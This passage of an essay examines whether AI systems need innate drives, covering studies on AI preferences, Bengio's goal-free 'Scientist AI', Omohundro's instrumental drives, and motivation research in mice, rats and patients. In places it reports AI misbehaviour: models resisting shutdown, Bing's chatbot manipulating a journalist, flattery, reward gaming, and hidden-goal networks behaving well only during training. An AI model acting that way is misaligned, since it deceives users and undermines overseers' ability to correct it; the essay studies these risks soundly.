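| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

These networks had not yet gone through post-training, so neither rewards nor human approval had shaped their choices. The drop from 40% to 6% in new situations also suggests that they learned more than the answers to particular questions. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the network that had read about well-behaved AIs still chose badly less often than the ordinary one (9% of the time against 34%).

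The bad examples had a weaker effect. They made no difference in new situations, and after post-training the network that had read them unexpectedly did better than the ordinary one. The good examples didn't protect against emergent misalignment. The networks also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are too weak for anything more realistic. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn from text alone how an AI like itself is supposed to choose, but weaker evidence that it would stick to that choice when it met obstacles.

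### Do models have preferences?

An agent with motives should rank outcomes fairly consistently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by giving language models hundreds of outcomes in pairs, such as receiving $5,000 or physicists discovering a new particle, and making them pick one. They asked each question several times and in both orders. They then assigned every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and looked for the values that best fitted the choices. In this model, the probability of preferring x to y is

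P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model that chose at random, or preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, would fit badly.

The fit was better for more capable models, with a correlation of about −0.77 between a model's score on a general knowledge test and the error of the fit. Some of the preferences were disturbing. One model, for example, would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they get larger, and that these systems go beyond repeating biases in the training text.

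That seems too strong, because the preferences depend heavily on wording. One reader reran part of the experiment with GPT-4o, spelling out who would die under each option. In the model's choices, one atheist's life counted as much as 5.9 Christian lives with the original wording, but only 1.4 with the new wording. The lead author replied that the two wordings describe different situations, which is fair, but also reported that letting models reason first brought such ratios much closer to 1. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found an even bigger swing across 82 models, which chose an option 4.3% of the time under one description of a voting problem and 68.8% of the time under a logically equivalent one.

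People are sensitive to wording too, so this doesn't show that models have no preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found broadly stable attitudes to money and risk, and every model in the study was averse to risk. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it. ("Innate" in the title can't mean present before learning, because a network with random weights has no view about money.)

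Zhou (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, raises a more important doubt about whether stated preferences affect how models behave. Models were offered outcomes they had ranked highly in return for good work. Their work was no better than when they were offered outcomes they had ranked low, or offered nothing. If a person worked no harder for a prize than for a punishment, we would doubt that they cared about either. But a model would also behave this way if it was already doing its best or didn't believe the offer.

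Watching what models choose is a better test than asking what they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) does this with pairs of real-world tasks. It criticises an earlier experiment whose supposedly real choices were only hypothetical, and cites another that found models only moderately coherent. These results suggest that models have real tendencies to choose some things over others, and that these tendencies can affect what a model chooses without increasing its effort. This is a more limited kind of wanting than hunger, which affects both choice and effort.

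### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton would say that motives learned from human text don't amount to a goal. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. The model's knowledge is also second-hand. For example, it learned that stoves are hot by reading what people wrote after touching them.

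This objection combines a point about acting with a point about learning. A network that tries another control when the first one fails to warm a room is acting for an outcome, even if its weights are frozen. But with frozen weights, the result has no lasting effect on the network, so it will be no better at heating the next room. An animal also learns from the results of its actions, and Sutton is right that predicting existing text involves nothing like this.

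In posts from 2026, Byrnes takes a middle position. He thinks that language models get most of their abilities from imitation, including their concepts and the basic moves in reasoning, such as going back a step or checking an assumption, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use each move. This can make a large difference. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed in about 36% of attempts, although it could already perform every step before that training.

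Byrnes also compares the two contributions in bits, counting one bit for each doubling of the chance of success. Suppose a random network has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of doing some task, imitation raises the chance to 0.001, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.9. Imitation supplies about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. The figures are invented, but Byrnes thinks real ones would be just as lopsided.

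A reader objected that counting bits is a poor guide to motives. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes information but has nothing to do with a model's motives, whereas a goal might take very little information and greatly change the model's behavior. Byrnes accepted much of this but replied that in the coat example, the goal-like part also came from imitation. The experiments on emergent misalignment support both of them. The villain persona seems to come from human text, as Byrnes would expect, but 6,000 examples were enough to bring it out, and Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless ones to suppress it again.

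Byrnes also thinks there are things imitation can't supply, including the ability to go on learning, which is the subject of a March 2026 post. A model can imitate what a mathematician writes on a given day, but the mathematician's brain also changes over years of work, and those changes aren't in the text. Byrnes believes that language models will never match people at figuring things out over long periods, but states this as an opinion and doesn't defend it in the July post. The claim is also mostly about ability, since a model could have thoroughly human motives and still be unable to learn a new trade.

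### Four training signals

The language models that people use are trained with much more than imitation. In August 2026, Byrnes linked four training signals to four kinds of misbehaviour.

| Training signal | Typical misbehaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a journalist to leave his wife in 2023 |
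| Approval from people | Flattery | GPT-4o's excessive praise for its users |
| An automatic checker, such as a program's tests | Ruthless pursuit of exactly what the checker measures | The hacking of Hugging Face in 2026 |
| Approval from another language model | Lies and tricks, where the judge might fall for them | Models that make poor work look successful |

Only the first row is imitation. The other three are forms of approval or reward, so an ordinary assistant is a poor test of whether a network can learn its motives from text alone. The Bing chatbot is a better test because, according to Byrnes, its makers used no reinforcement learning. It acted proud and jealous and picked fights, as many people in its training text do, although nobody had rewarded it for this.

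The table's rows overlap more than they appear to. Byrnes puts emergent misalignment in the first row, but Wang and colleagues also produced it using a grader's score as the reward. Byrnes could reply that the score only selected a character the network had already learned by imitation. That is probably right, and it means the same reward can have very different effects depending on what text a network was trained on.

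Byrnes expects an AI trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning to have some faults from each. On this view, an AI that got all its abilities from reinforcement learning would pursue its reward ruthlessly. Imitation gives language models some ordinary human decency along with human vices, and more reinforcement learning weakens that decency, though Byrnes doesn't know how fast. If that is right, motives learned from text are real but fragile, and companies weaken them whenever they use rewards to make their models more capable.

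### Borrowed motives

A language model that acquires human motives is consistent with Hume's view, since it still has to rank a warm room above a cold one, but it refutes the stronger claim that the ranking must exist before learning starts. The networks trained on text about well-behaved AIs began with random weights and a rule for reducing prediction errors. That rule doesn't favor an honest AI over a treacherous one, so the networks learned the difference from the text.

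The text that language models learn from came mostly from people, or from models that had learned from people. People write about being cold because cold feels bad to them, and they write about loyalty and revenge because, if Byrnes is right, the hypothalamus and brainstem make those things matter to them. A network trained only on centuries of rainfall records could become very good at predicting rain, but the records contain no motives for it to imitate. So language models show that an individual agent can do without innate drives, but not that motives could have arisen if nobody had ever had such drives.

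Motives borrowed from human text also lack the bodily signals that regulate them in people. A person stops being hungry after a meal because the body detects the food. A model playing a hungry character stops asking for food when a person in the story probably would. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It had copied what a helpful shopkeeper says, but it had no body with which to make the delivery. Lacking a body may matter little for a motive like honesty, which doesn't depend on one, but it matters more for motives that people keep in check by getting tired, full or bored.

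The difference between innate drives and motives learned from text may matter most when nobody has written about a situation or when nobody has given the model a task. Someone who bites into an unknown fruit and finds it bitter has an immediate reason to stop eating, even if no book mentions the fruit. A model whose motives come only from text has to rely on what people wrote about similar fruit, unless its developers add a signal that serves the same function as taste.

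## The view that AI should be given no drives

If a network needs drives as well as facts before it will act, a designer could leave the drives out. Much of what people want from an AI is an answer, such as whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether a program has a security hole. A system that only answered questions would have no reason to deceive anyone or to stop people from switching it off. Its designers would also avoid the unsolved problem of writing down a goal that stays harmless when a very capable system pursues it.

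Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, is the best-known defender of this plan. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero's plain-language overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and remove most of the other two. Its model is a law of physics such as gravity, which pulls an apple down in the same way no matter who is under the tree.

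Bengio and colleagues also argue that, if their approach works, the Scientist AI would become safer as it became more capable. A more capable agent pursues a badly written goal more effectively, so it does more damage. The Scientist AI's training has a single best solution, which is the correct set of probabilities given its data and starting assumptions, and more computing power should bring it closer to that solution.

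### How the Scientist AI would learn

Language models pick up human motives because they learn to continue what people write. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the training data so that each claim comes with its source. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true even though the claim is false. The system then treats the claim itself as an unknown and estimates its probability from who said what and why they might have said it.

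For example, suppose 70% of used cars have never been in a crash, and a seller says that this one hasn't. If sellers say this 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, the probability that the car has never crashed rises only from 0.70 to 0.71. The same claim from a mechanic who makes it 95% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false would raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.96. A network that imitates text learns to write the seller's claim, whereas the Scientist AI should learn that the claim is weak evidence.

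Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for this rewriting in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, but they don't give a finished algorithm. They also make the strong assumption that the system will keep distinguishing "X" from "someone said X" in subjects such as politics and history, where almost all the data are things people said.

The system has two parts. A generator proposes explanations, such as the steps of a proof, and an estimator estimates how probable each one is. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can be inventive or even misleading, because its proposals have little effect unless the estimator assigns them a high probability.

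To keep the estimator neutral, LawZero requires *consequence invariance*, meaning that training must never favour an estimate because of the effects of using it. For example, the estimator can learn that shouting "fire" would empty a theatre, but training never rewards it for causing people to leave.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a counter that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The estimator publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right, and if that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true one. An estimator with the goal of getting the counter to 10 would push it right from anywhere below 10. But nothing in this world distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant estimator has to treat them as mirror images. If it forecasts a step to the right with probability 0.7 at position 3,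 it has to forecast one with probability 0.3 at position −3, which pushes the counter away from 10.

An estimator that steered the counter toward 0 would pass this test, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They also require the symmetry only of the training process and prove it only for the ideal estimator, so an imperfect estimator could violate it.

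### What evolution selected for

*The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) gives a more general reason to think that AI can do without drives. People expect an intelligent machine to protect itself because every intelligent creature they have met is a product of evolution. An animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so its abilities evolved to keep it alive. Training instead adjusts a network's weights to improve its results on a task. Even a version that performs badly is useful, since its errors show how to change the weights, and training does not reward any version for lasting longer. For example, training a program to win a game does not train it to want to play.

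Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasant. The comparison slightly weakens the argument, because breeders started with wolves that already had strong survival drives, and dogs still feel hunger and fear. A network with random weights starts with no such drives.

Drexler allows that AI systems may try to preserve themselves. They can copy the wish to survive from human text, or learn it from rewards for tasks that they can finish only if they keep running. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models with unfinished tasks resisted shutdown. Drexler argues that such behaviour depends on particular training choices, so developers can choose differently. He worries more about selection for pleasing people, which has already produced social media feeds that hold users' attention in ways that harm their judgement.

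### Whether accuracy is a goal

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would lead an AI to protect itself and acquire resources. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess will win fewer games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire money, which would buy more computers and so improve its play. These "drives" aren't innate, since the robot works them out from the goal it already has.

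The argument therefore applies only to systems that act on a goal. A system that can reason about winning at chess but has no preference for winning has no reason to protect itself.

Omohundro's supporters can reply that accurate prediction is itself a goal, and that a system that wanted to be accurate would also benefit from more computers and from a world where less happened. Bengio and colleagues answer that their training wouldn't teach the estimator to pursue such advantages. If it distorted one answer to make later events easier to predict, it would score worse on the current question and gain nothing afterwards, because the training data are fixed. Training therefore discourages such distortions. The estimator doesn't seek out evidence either. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them, whereas a curious learner would look for an experiment to tell them apart.

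This is a good answer to the claim that training for accuracy produces a *desire* for accuracy. But a network could still acquire some other goal by accident and predict well in the meantime. Its training score alone wouldn't reveal that goal, because its answers could be as accurate as those of a network without it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose people will empty their accounts if a trusted AI announces that their bank is likely to fail. If the AI publishes a probability of 0.1, they stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If it publishes 0.98, they panic and the bank fails with probability 0.98. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has the lower expected prediction loss (0.10 against 0.33) because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. An AI that learned from how its published forecasts turned out would therefore reduce its loss by publishing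 the forecast that makes the bank likely to fail.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. That removes the incentive, but the forecast may then be wrong about the real world, where people read it. LawZero's newer method uses the estimator to answer several hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published figure were 0.1, and if it were 0.98. Each question has one right answer. A separate program then chooses which figure to publish by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. Sometimes no forecast is right, as when drivers avoid every road forecast to be busy. The program then picks the forecast that comes closest to being right.

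Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem. The AI publishes only one figure, so nobody observes what the other figure would have done. The publishing rule also ranks a solvent bank above a failed one. So the system as a whole does have a preference, although LawZero has moved it out of the network and into code that people can read.

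### Putting the goal back

A question-answerer can become an agent without any change to its weights. Suppose a program drafts ten emails to a supplier, uses the estimator to find which is most likely to get a lower price, sends that one, and adds the supplier's reply to its next question. The estimator has no goal of lowering the price, but the whole arrangement counts as an agent under the definition from *Discovering Agents* because it would send different emails if suppliers responded differently. It resembles the agent in the two rooms, with the estimator supplying the probabilities and the program supplying the rewards.

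Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a malicious user could build such a loop. Omohundro's argument would then apply to the loop, because a program that searched widely enough for ways to save money might find some that involved keeping itself running.

LawZero's proposed safeguards include limiting public users to questions about facts, so they couldn't ask what an expert chemist would do in their position. Another copy of the estimator would check each answer and withhold it if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. But several answers that each pass this check could be dangerous together. If the limit were a doubling of the odds, ten answers that each multiplied the odds by 1.6 would all pass, yet together they could raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 10%. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real system would also have to limit the total risk.

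Seth Herd, who spent more than twenty years building computer models of the brain, thinks developers will find it hard to resist giving AI systems goals, because goals make a system more capable. Herd uses "steering" more broadly than Byrnes does, for any part of a system that directs it towards goals. A simple game-playing program may use estimates of value only to train habits, while a better one also uses them to compare possible moves before choosing. People can go further and start from a goal, such as opening a shop, then work backwards to the premises, stock and loan they will need.

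The generator in LawZero's design could also propose such a plan, so a system without goals of its own could still be useful for planning. But someone has to carry out the plan and change it when the loan falls through, and a system that does this by itself saves people a lot of work. When Herd made the argument, AI agents had achieved little, and experiments showed only weak benefits from breaking problems into parts. Agents have improved greatly since then, which supports Herd's prediction.

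Drexler replies that large organisations already separate planning, choosing and doing. AI systems could draft competing plans, people could choose between them, and other AI systems could carry out the parts, each with a limited budget and authority. Drexler adds that pessimists have to show that *every* sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, so a single design that doesn't would refute them. This is a fair point about what is possible, but a company that waits for people to approve each plan may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the safe design also has to be good enough for companies to choose it.

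### What has to stay true

The plan works only if prediction stays free of goals when the predictor is very capable. Bengio and colleagues offer a theorem about this. They group possible estimators by the size of their error and call an estimator dangerous if, despite the checks on its answers, using it would raise the odds of a specified catastrophe too much. In simplified notation,

P(training produces a dangerous estimator) ≤ C × R.

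R is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice, so the conclusion depends on the arguments that they are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, the estimator checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harm would require it to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one estimator in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

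They offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the number could be far larger. The same weights produce every answer, so an estimator that overlooks the danger of flattery in one conversation will probably overlook it in others. If one estimator in 100,000 had that flaw, R would be at least 10⁻⁵. The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that errors occur together, since training on insecure code changed answers on unrelated subjects. Bengio and colleagues expect a systematic error to contradict the estimator's other answers, and they expect training to penalise the contradiction. That seems plausible for a flaw that affects common questions, but less so for one that matters only in rare situations.

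Experiments could show that R is too large, by finding many dangerous estimators with similar errors, but they couldn't prove that it is small. By November 2026, LawZero had not published results from a trained Scientist AI. In one experiment on LawZero's research page, ordinary language models learned to tell whether researchers had disturbed their internal activity by switching parts of it off or by adding noise. Some training methods switch parts off, and engineers sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a network with a hidden goal could use such clues to behave well only during training.

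The plan also depends on people not adding goals to the predictor, but Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the world is already demanding and building agents with goals. LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail for other companies' models, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027.

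A predictor with no stake in the outcome could be a good guardrail, which estimates what an agent's proposed action would lead to and blocks the action if the risk is too high. However, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. With a small change, the surrounding program could instead use the same estimates to select whichever action was most likely to make money.

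## Whether knowledge and motivation come apart in brains and machines

LawZero's plan assumes that a designer can keep a system's knowledge and leave out its motives. Brains offer some evidence on whether the two can be separated, because an altered gene, an injury or a drug sometimes seems to remove one and spare the other. It is hard to show that the knowledge is still there, though, because an animal that does nothing may lack the motive, not know what to do, or be too weak to do it.

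### Mice that starve beside food

Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, created mice that couldn't make dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. They switched off a gene that dopamine neurons need to make it, but kept the gene working in cells that make the related chemical noradrenaline. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they became inactive and stopped eating. Their dopamine neurons had grown and connected much as usual. Within minutes of an injection of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, the mice ate more than ordinary mice.

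Palmiter (2008) explains in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* that the effect of L-dopa lasts about ten hours, and that without daily treatment the mice starve by four weeks of age, even with unlimited tasty food. The drug works much too fast to have taught them how to eat, so they must already have had the necessary circuits.

It is less clear that dopamine-deficient mice lacked only the motive to eat. In *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*, Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999) found that untreated mice approached food and chewed it, but ate less than a tenth of what they needed. About 9% of the normal amount of dopamine in the striatum was enough to restore feeding. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017) filmed such mice at night with a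 soft food gel. Three days after their last dose, the mice went to the gel about as often as ordinary mice and stayed about as long, but ate much less. Fujita and colleagues concluded that the mice had kept their motivation to eat.

That conclusion may go too far, because Fujita and colleagues counted any contact between a mouse's mouth and the gel as eating. The mice may also have developed another way to control their feeding. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped ordinary mice from eating, but made no significant difference to mice that had grown up without dopamine. Still, an animal that keeps going to its food but doesn't swallow enough is a poor example of one that knows where the food is but doesn't want it.

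Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, put food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and tested mice that lacked dopamine. They gave the mice caffeine, which gets them moving without restoring their dopamine. The mice chose an arm at random, but ate all the food when they chose the right one. When the researchers later gave them L-dopa, which restores dopamine, the mice preferred the arm with the food on the first day of treatment. They must have learned where the food was during the earlier sessions, when they weren't using that knowledge to reach it. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that dopamine is needed for wanting a reward, but not for liking it or learning about it.

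The same laboratory then got a different result with levers. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave ten mice L-dopa and trained them to press either of two levers for food. They then changed the rule so that only the lever under a flashing light worked. For twelve daily sessions, five mice received L-dopa and five received caffeine. Only the mice on L-dopa came to prefer the working lever. All ten then received L-dopa for twelve more sessions.

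If the caffeine group had learned which lever worked without showing it, as in the maze, they should have preferred it from the first of these later sessions. Instead they improved gradually, although somewhat faster than the other group had, so they may have learned a little. The way they collected their food may explain why they didn't learn more. Mice on L-dopa reached the pellet within about five seconds of pressing the lever, while mice on caffeine wandered round the chamber and seemed to find it by accident, perhaps too late to connect it with the press.

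So knowledge and motivation were separable in the maze, but at the levers a lack of motivation may have kept the mice from learning. That supports the claim that motives direct learning as well as action. Robinson and colleagues also used a virus to restore dopamine only in the pathway to the upper part of the striatum. The treated mice learned to use the levers normally and worked as hard as ordinary mice, even when six pellets required 300 presses.

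### Patients who wait for a prompt

A rare condition called *auto-activation deficit* is especially informative because people can report what is on their minds. According to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* (2019), patients tend to stay in the same place all day without speaking or starting anything, but they can respond normally when someone asks them a question or gives them a task. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, trace the condition to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. Their patients typically said that their minds were empty when nothing was stimulating them.

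Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, after poisoning or a lack of oxygen. The patients had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities. Some carried out compulsive activities, occasionally very elaborate ones. Losing their drive therefore didn't stop everything they did unprompted, and it may have spared routines that people carry out without wanting anything from them.

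*Disconnecting force from money* tested what the patients had lost by asking them to squeeze a handgrip. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, squeezing harder won them a larger share of a sum of money that varied. The patients could adjust their grip to instructions, but they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones. Their skin still reacted to the money, as it does when something matters to a person. They apparently registered that a large sum was better, but this no longer affected how hard they tried.

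These patients are about the closest medical example of people who know what would be good and do nothing about it. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* proposes that motivation is a separate function that links emotion to action. But motivation is rarely the only thing affected. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that many patients also have trouble with planning and self-control, although some show no intellectual problems. When Laplane and colleagues scanned seven of their eight patients, the front of the cortex was less active than the rest of the brain, so the damage had effects well beyond the basal ganglia. Prompting patients to act doesn't always work fully, and its effects wear off.

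Some researchers think the patients want to act but have trouble starting. Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare the condition to the way people with Parkinson's disease can freeze in the middle of a walk, usually while still wanting to keep going. The reports of an empty mind are some evidence against this explanation for auto-activation deficit, because people who wanted to act but couldn't start would probably have the plan in mind and feel frustrated.

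The empty mind is also hard to explain if people simply store facts until they want something, because the thought of lunch doesn't come to these patients until somebody mentions it. This fits Byrnes's idea that the brain keeps or drops thoughts according to how good they seem, so that a person needs motivation to think as well as to move. It doesn't confirm his view that the values themselves come from innate drives, because Byrnes counts the striatum as part of the learning subsystem and nothing in these studies suggests that the patients had lost hunger or pain.

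### Moral knowledge without moral concern

Byrnes's argument that an AI could be clever without being kind relies partly on the existence of people who understand ethics but don't care about it. The usual example is psychopathy, a condition that involves a lack of guilt and empathy, often with impulsive or criminal behaviour. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found that psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record judged moral dilemmas in much the same way.

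An older experiment suggests the opposite. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair asked offenders about acts that hurt somebody, such as hitting another child, and acts that only break a rule, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, think that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that talking in class would then be fine. The psychopathic offenders said that both kinds of act would still be wrong, and they mentioned the victim's suffering less often. Blair proposed that children normally learn to distinguish the two because other people's distress upsets them, so someone who isn't upset by it wouldn't learn the distinction.

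A simpler explanation was that offenders who hope for release have a reason to condemn everything. In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed that reason by telling 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts most people consider wrong even without a rule against them, so that anyone who condemned them all would get a poor score. Total psychopathy scores no longer predicted how well the prisoners did, though scores on some components still did. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld pooled the research in 2018 and found a real but small link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

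Most moral knowledge therefore seems to survive without much moral concern. The small link that remains may reflect a gap in knowledge, or it may come from people who know the usual answer and disagree with it. These studies also don't show whether knowledge can exist without any motives, since psychopathic people still want plenty of things. They lack one kind of motive, and they behave quite differently from a patient who sits still all day.

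### A disgusting lever becomes attractive

If knowledge and motivation are separate, it should also be possible to change what an animal wants, leave its knowledge alone, and see it act differently at once. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did this with salt. (This Robinson is not the one who studied the mice.)

Researchers trained twelve rats in a chamber with three metal levers. When one lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. When the second appeared, the tube delivered sugar water, and when the third appeared, it delivered nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

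One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body react as if it is dangerously short of salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so these rats had never been in that state. The next day the researchers presented the levers again, without any salt or sugar.

| What the lever had announced | Normal state | First time short of salt |
|---|---|---|
| Very salty water | Retreated | Approached, sniffed and nibbled |
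| Sugar water | Approached and nibbled | Approached and nibbled |
| Nothing | Mostly ignored it | Mostly ignored it |

The first time the salt lever appeared in their new state, the rats went to it within seconds and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had only ever known its salt as disgusting and hadn't yet tasted it in this state. When they tasted it later that day, they licked their lips and paws, as rats do with sugar. After their salt levels returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever.

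A learner that only keeps a running average of past rewards can't do this. If every squirt had scored −3, the lever would still be worth −3 the next morning, and would improve only after the rat had tasted the salt and liked it. Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out rewards expected later, the attraction of a cue is

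V = r + log κ,

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ (kappa) depends on the state of its body and brain. In the normal state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the lever keeps its value of −3. If a shortage of salt raised κ to 100, the natural logarithm would be 4.6 and the lever would be worth 1.6. The model has to add something here, because multiplying −3 by 100 would only make the lever more repulsive.

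But the same κ can't apply to every cue. It would raise the third lever's value from 0 to 4.6, making it more attractive than the salt lever, yet the rats kept ignoring it. The bodily state must act on something more specific, and Robinson and Berridge think it acts on the rat's memory of how the salt tasted. The rat knew that the salt lever meant saltiness, so the lever became attractive when saltiness became good.

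This is the best evidence in the section that an innate drive can change how an animal uses knowledge it already has. The rats had never been short of salt, so they couldn't have learned that salt relieves a shortage. Like the agent in the two rooms, they made the opposite choice using the same map.

The new desire for salt may not affect everything a rat has learned to do. In some earlier experiments, rats had learned an action that got them salt, but when they first became short of salt, they didn't perform it more often until they had tasted salt again. Other experiments found an immediate change. Robinson and Berridge suspect that this depends on a distinctive cue, such as a lever or a smell, that can itself become attractive. A rat may be strongly drawn to a lever it associates with salt and still not realize that an action it learned earlier has become worth performing.

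The experiment also complicates the idea that dopamine turns knowledge into wanting. The combination of the lever and the salt shortage strongly activated the rats' nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives a lot of dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rodents short of salt wanted it just as much after the dopamine receptors there were blocked, so brains seem to have more than one route from a need to an action.

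Engineers have a practical reason to separate knowledge from motivation. *Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) describes a learning program by Shuvaev and colleagues that had to deal with changing priorities such as eating, drinking, playing and sleeping. Shuvaev and colleagues gave a neural network its current motivation as an extra input, so it could change its behaviour when its priorities changed without relearning the world. A program that learned a separate set of actions for each of these four priorities would have to learn about the world four times. This shows that knowledge and motivation can be separate in a neural network, at least when a designer supplies the motivation.

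### Language models with nothing to do

One might expect a language model with no task to behave like a patient with auto-activation deficit. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models from that year by telling them "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had a memory it could write to and a way to message a human operator. Whenever a model finished a response, a program immediately restarted it with its own notes. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the runs by what the model did.

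| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

None of the models sat idle. In one run, o3 started reading about how ants find food. Ants mark good routes with scent, and o3 proposed adding a second scent to mark bad ones. It turned this idea into an algorithm, wrote a program to test it, which it could not run, and found four mistakes in the code. In another run, Gemini predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, got it wrong, and designed a better experiment. An Opus run moved from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, to theories of consciousness.

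The models had more direction than "no task" suggests. The prompt described each one as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore. In the Gemini run, the operator answered a question about purpose by saying that the point was to see what the model would investigate if left free. The software could also warn a model that was repeating itself, although this rarely happened in such short runs. Most importantly, the program restarted the model after every response, so the model could not stay inactive. A patient with auto-activation deficit would probably also look much more active if someone at the bedside asked every few minutes what they wanted to explore.

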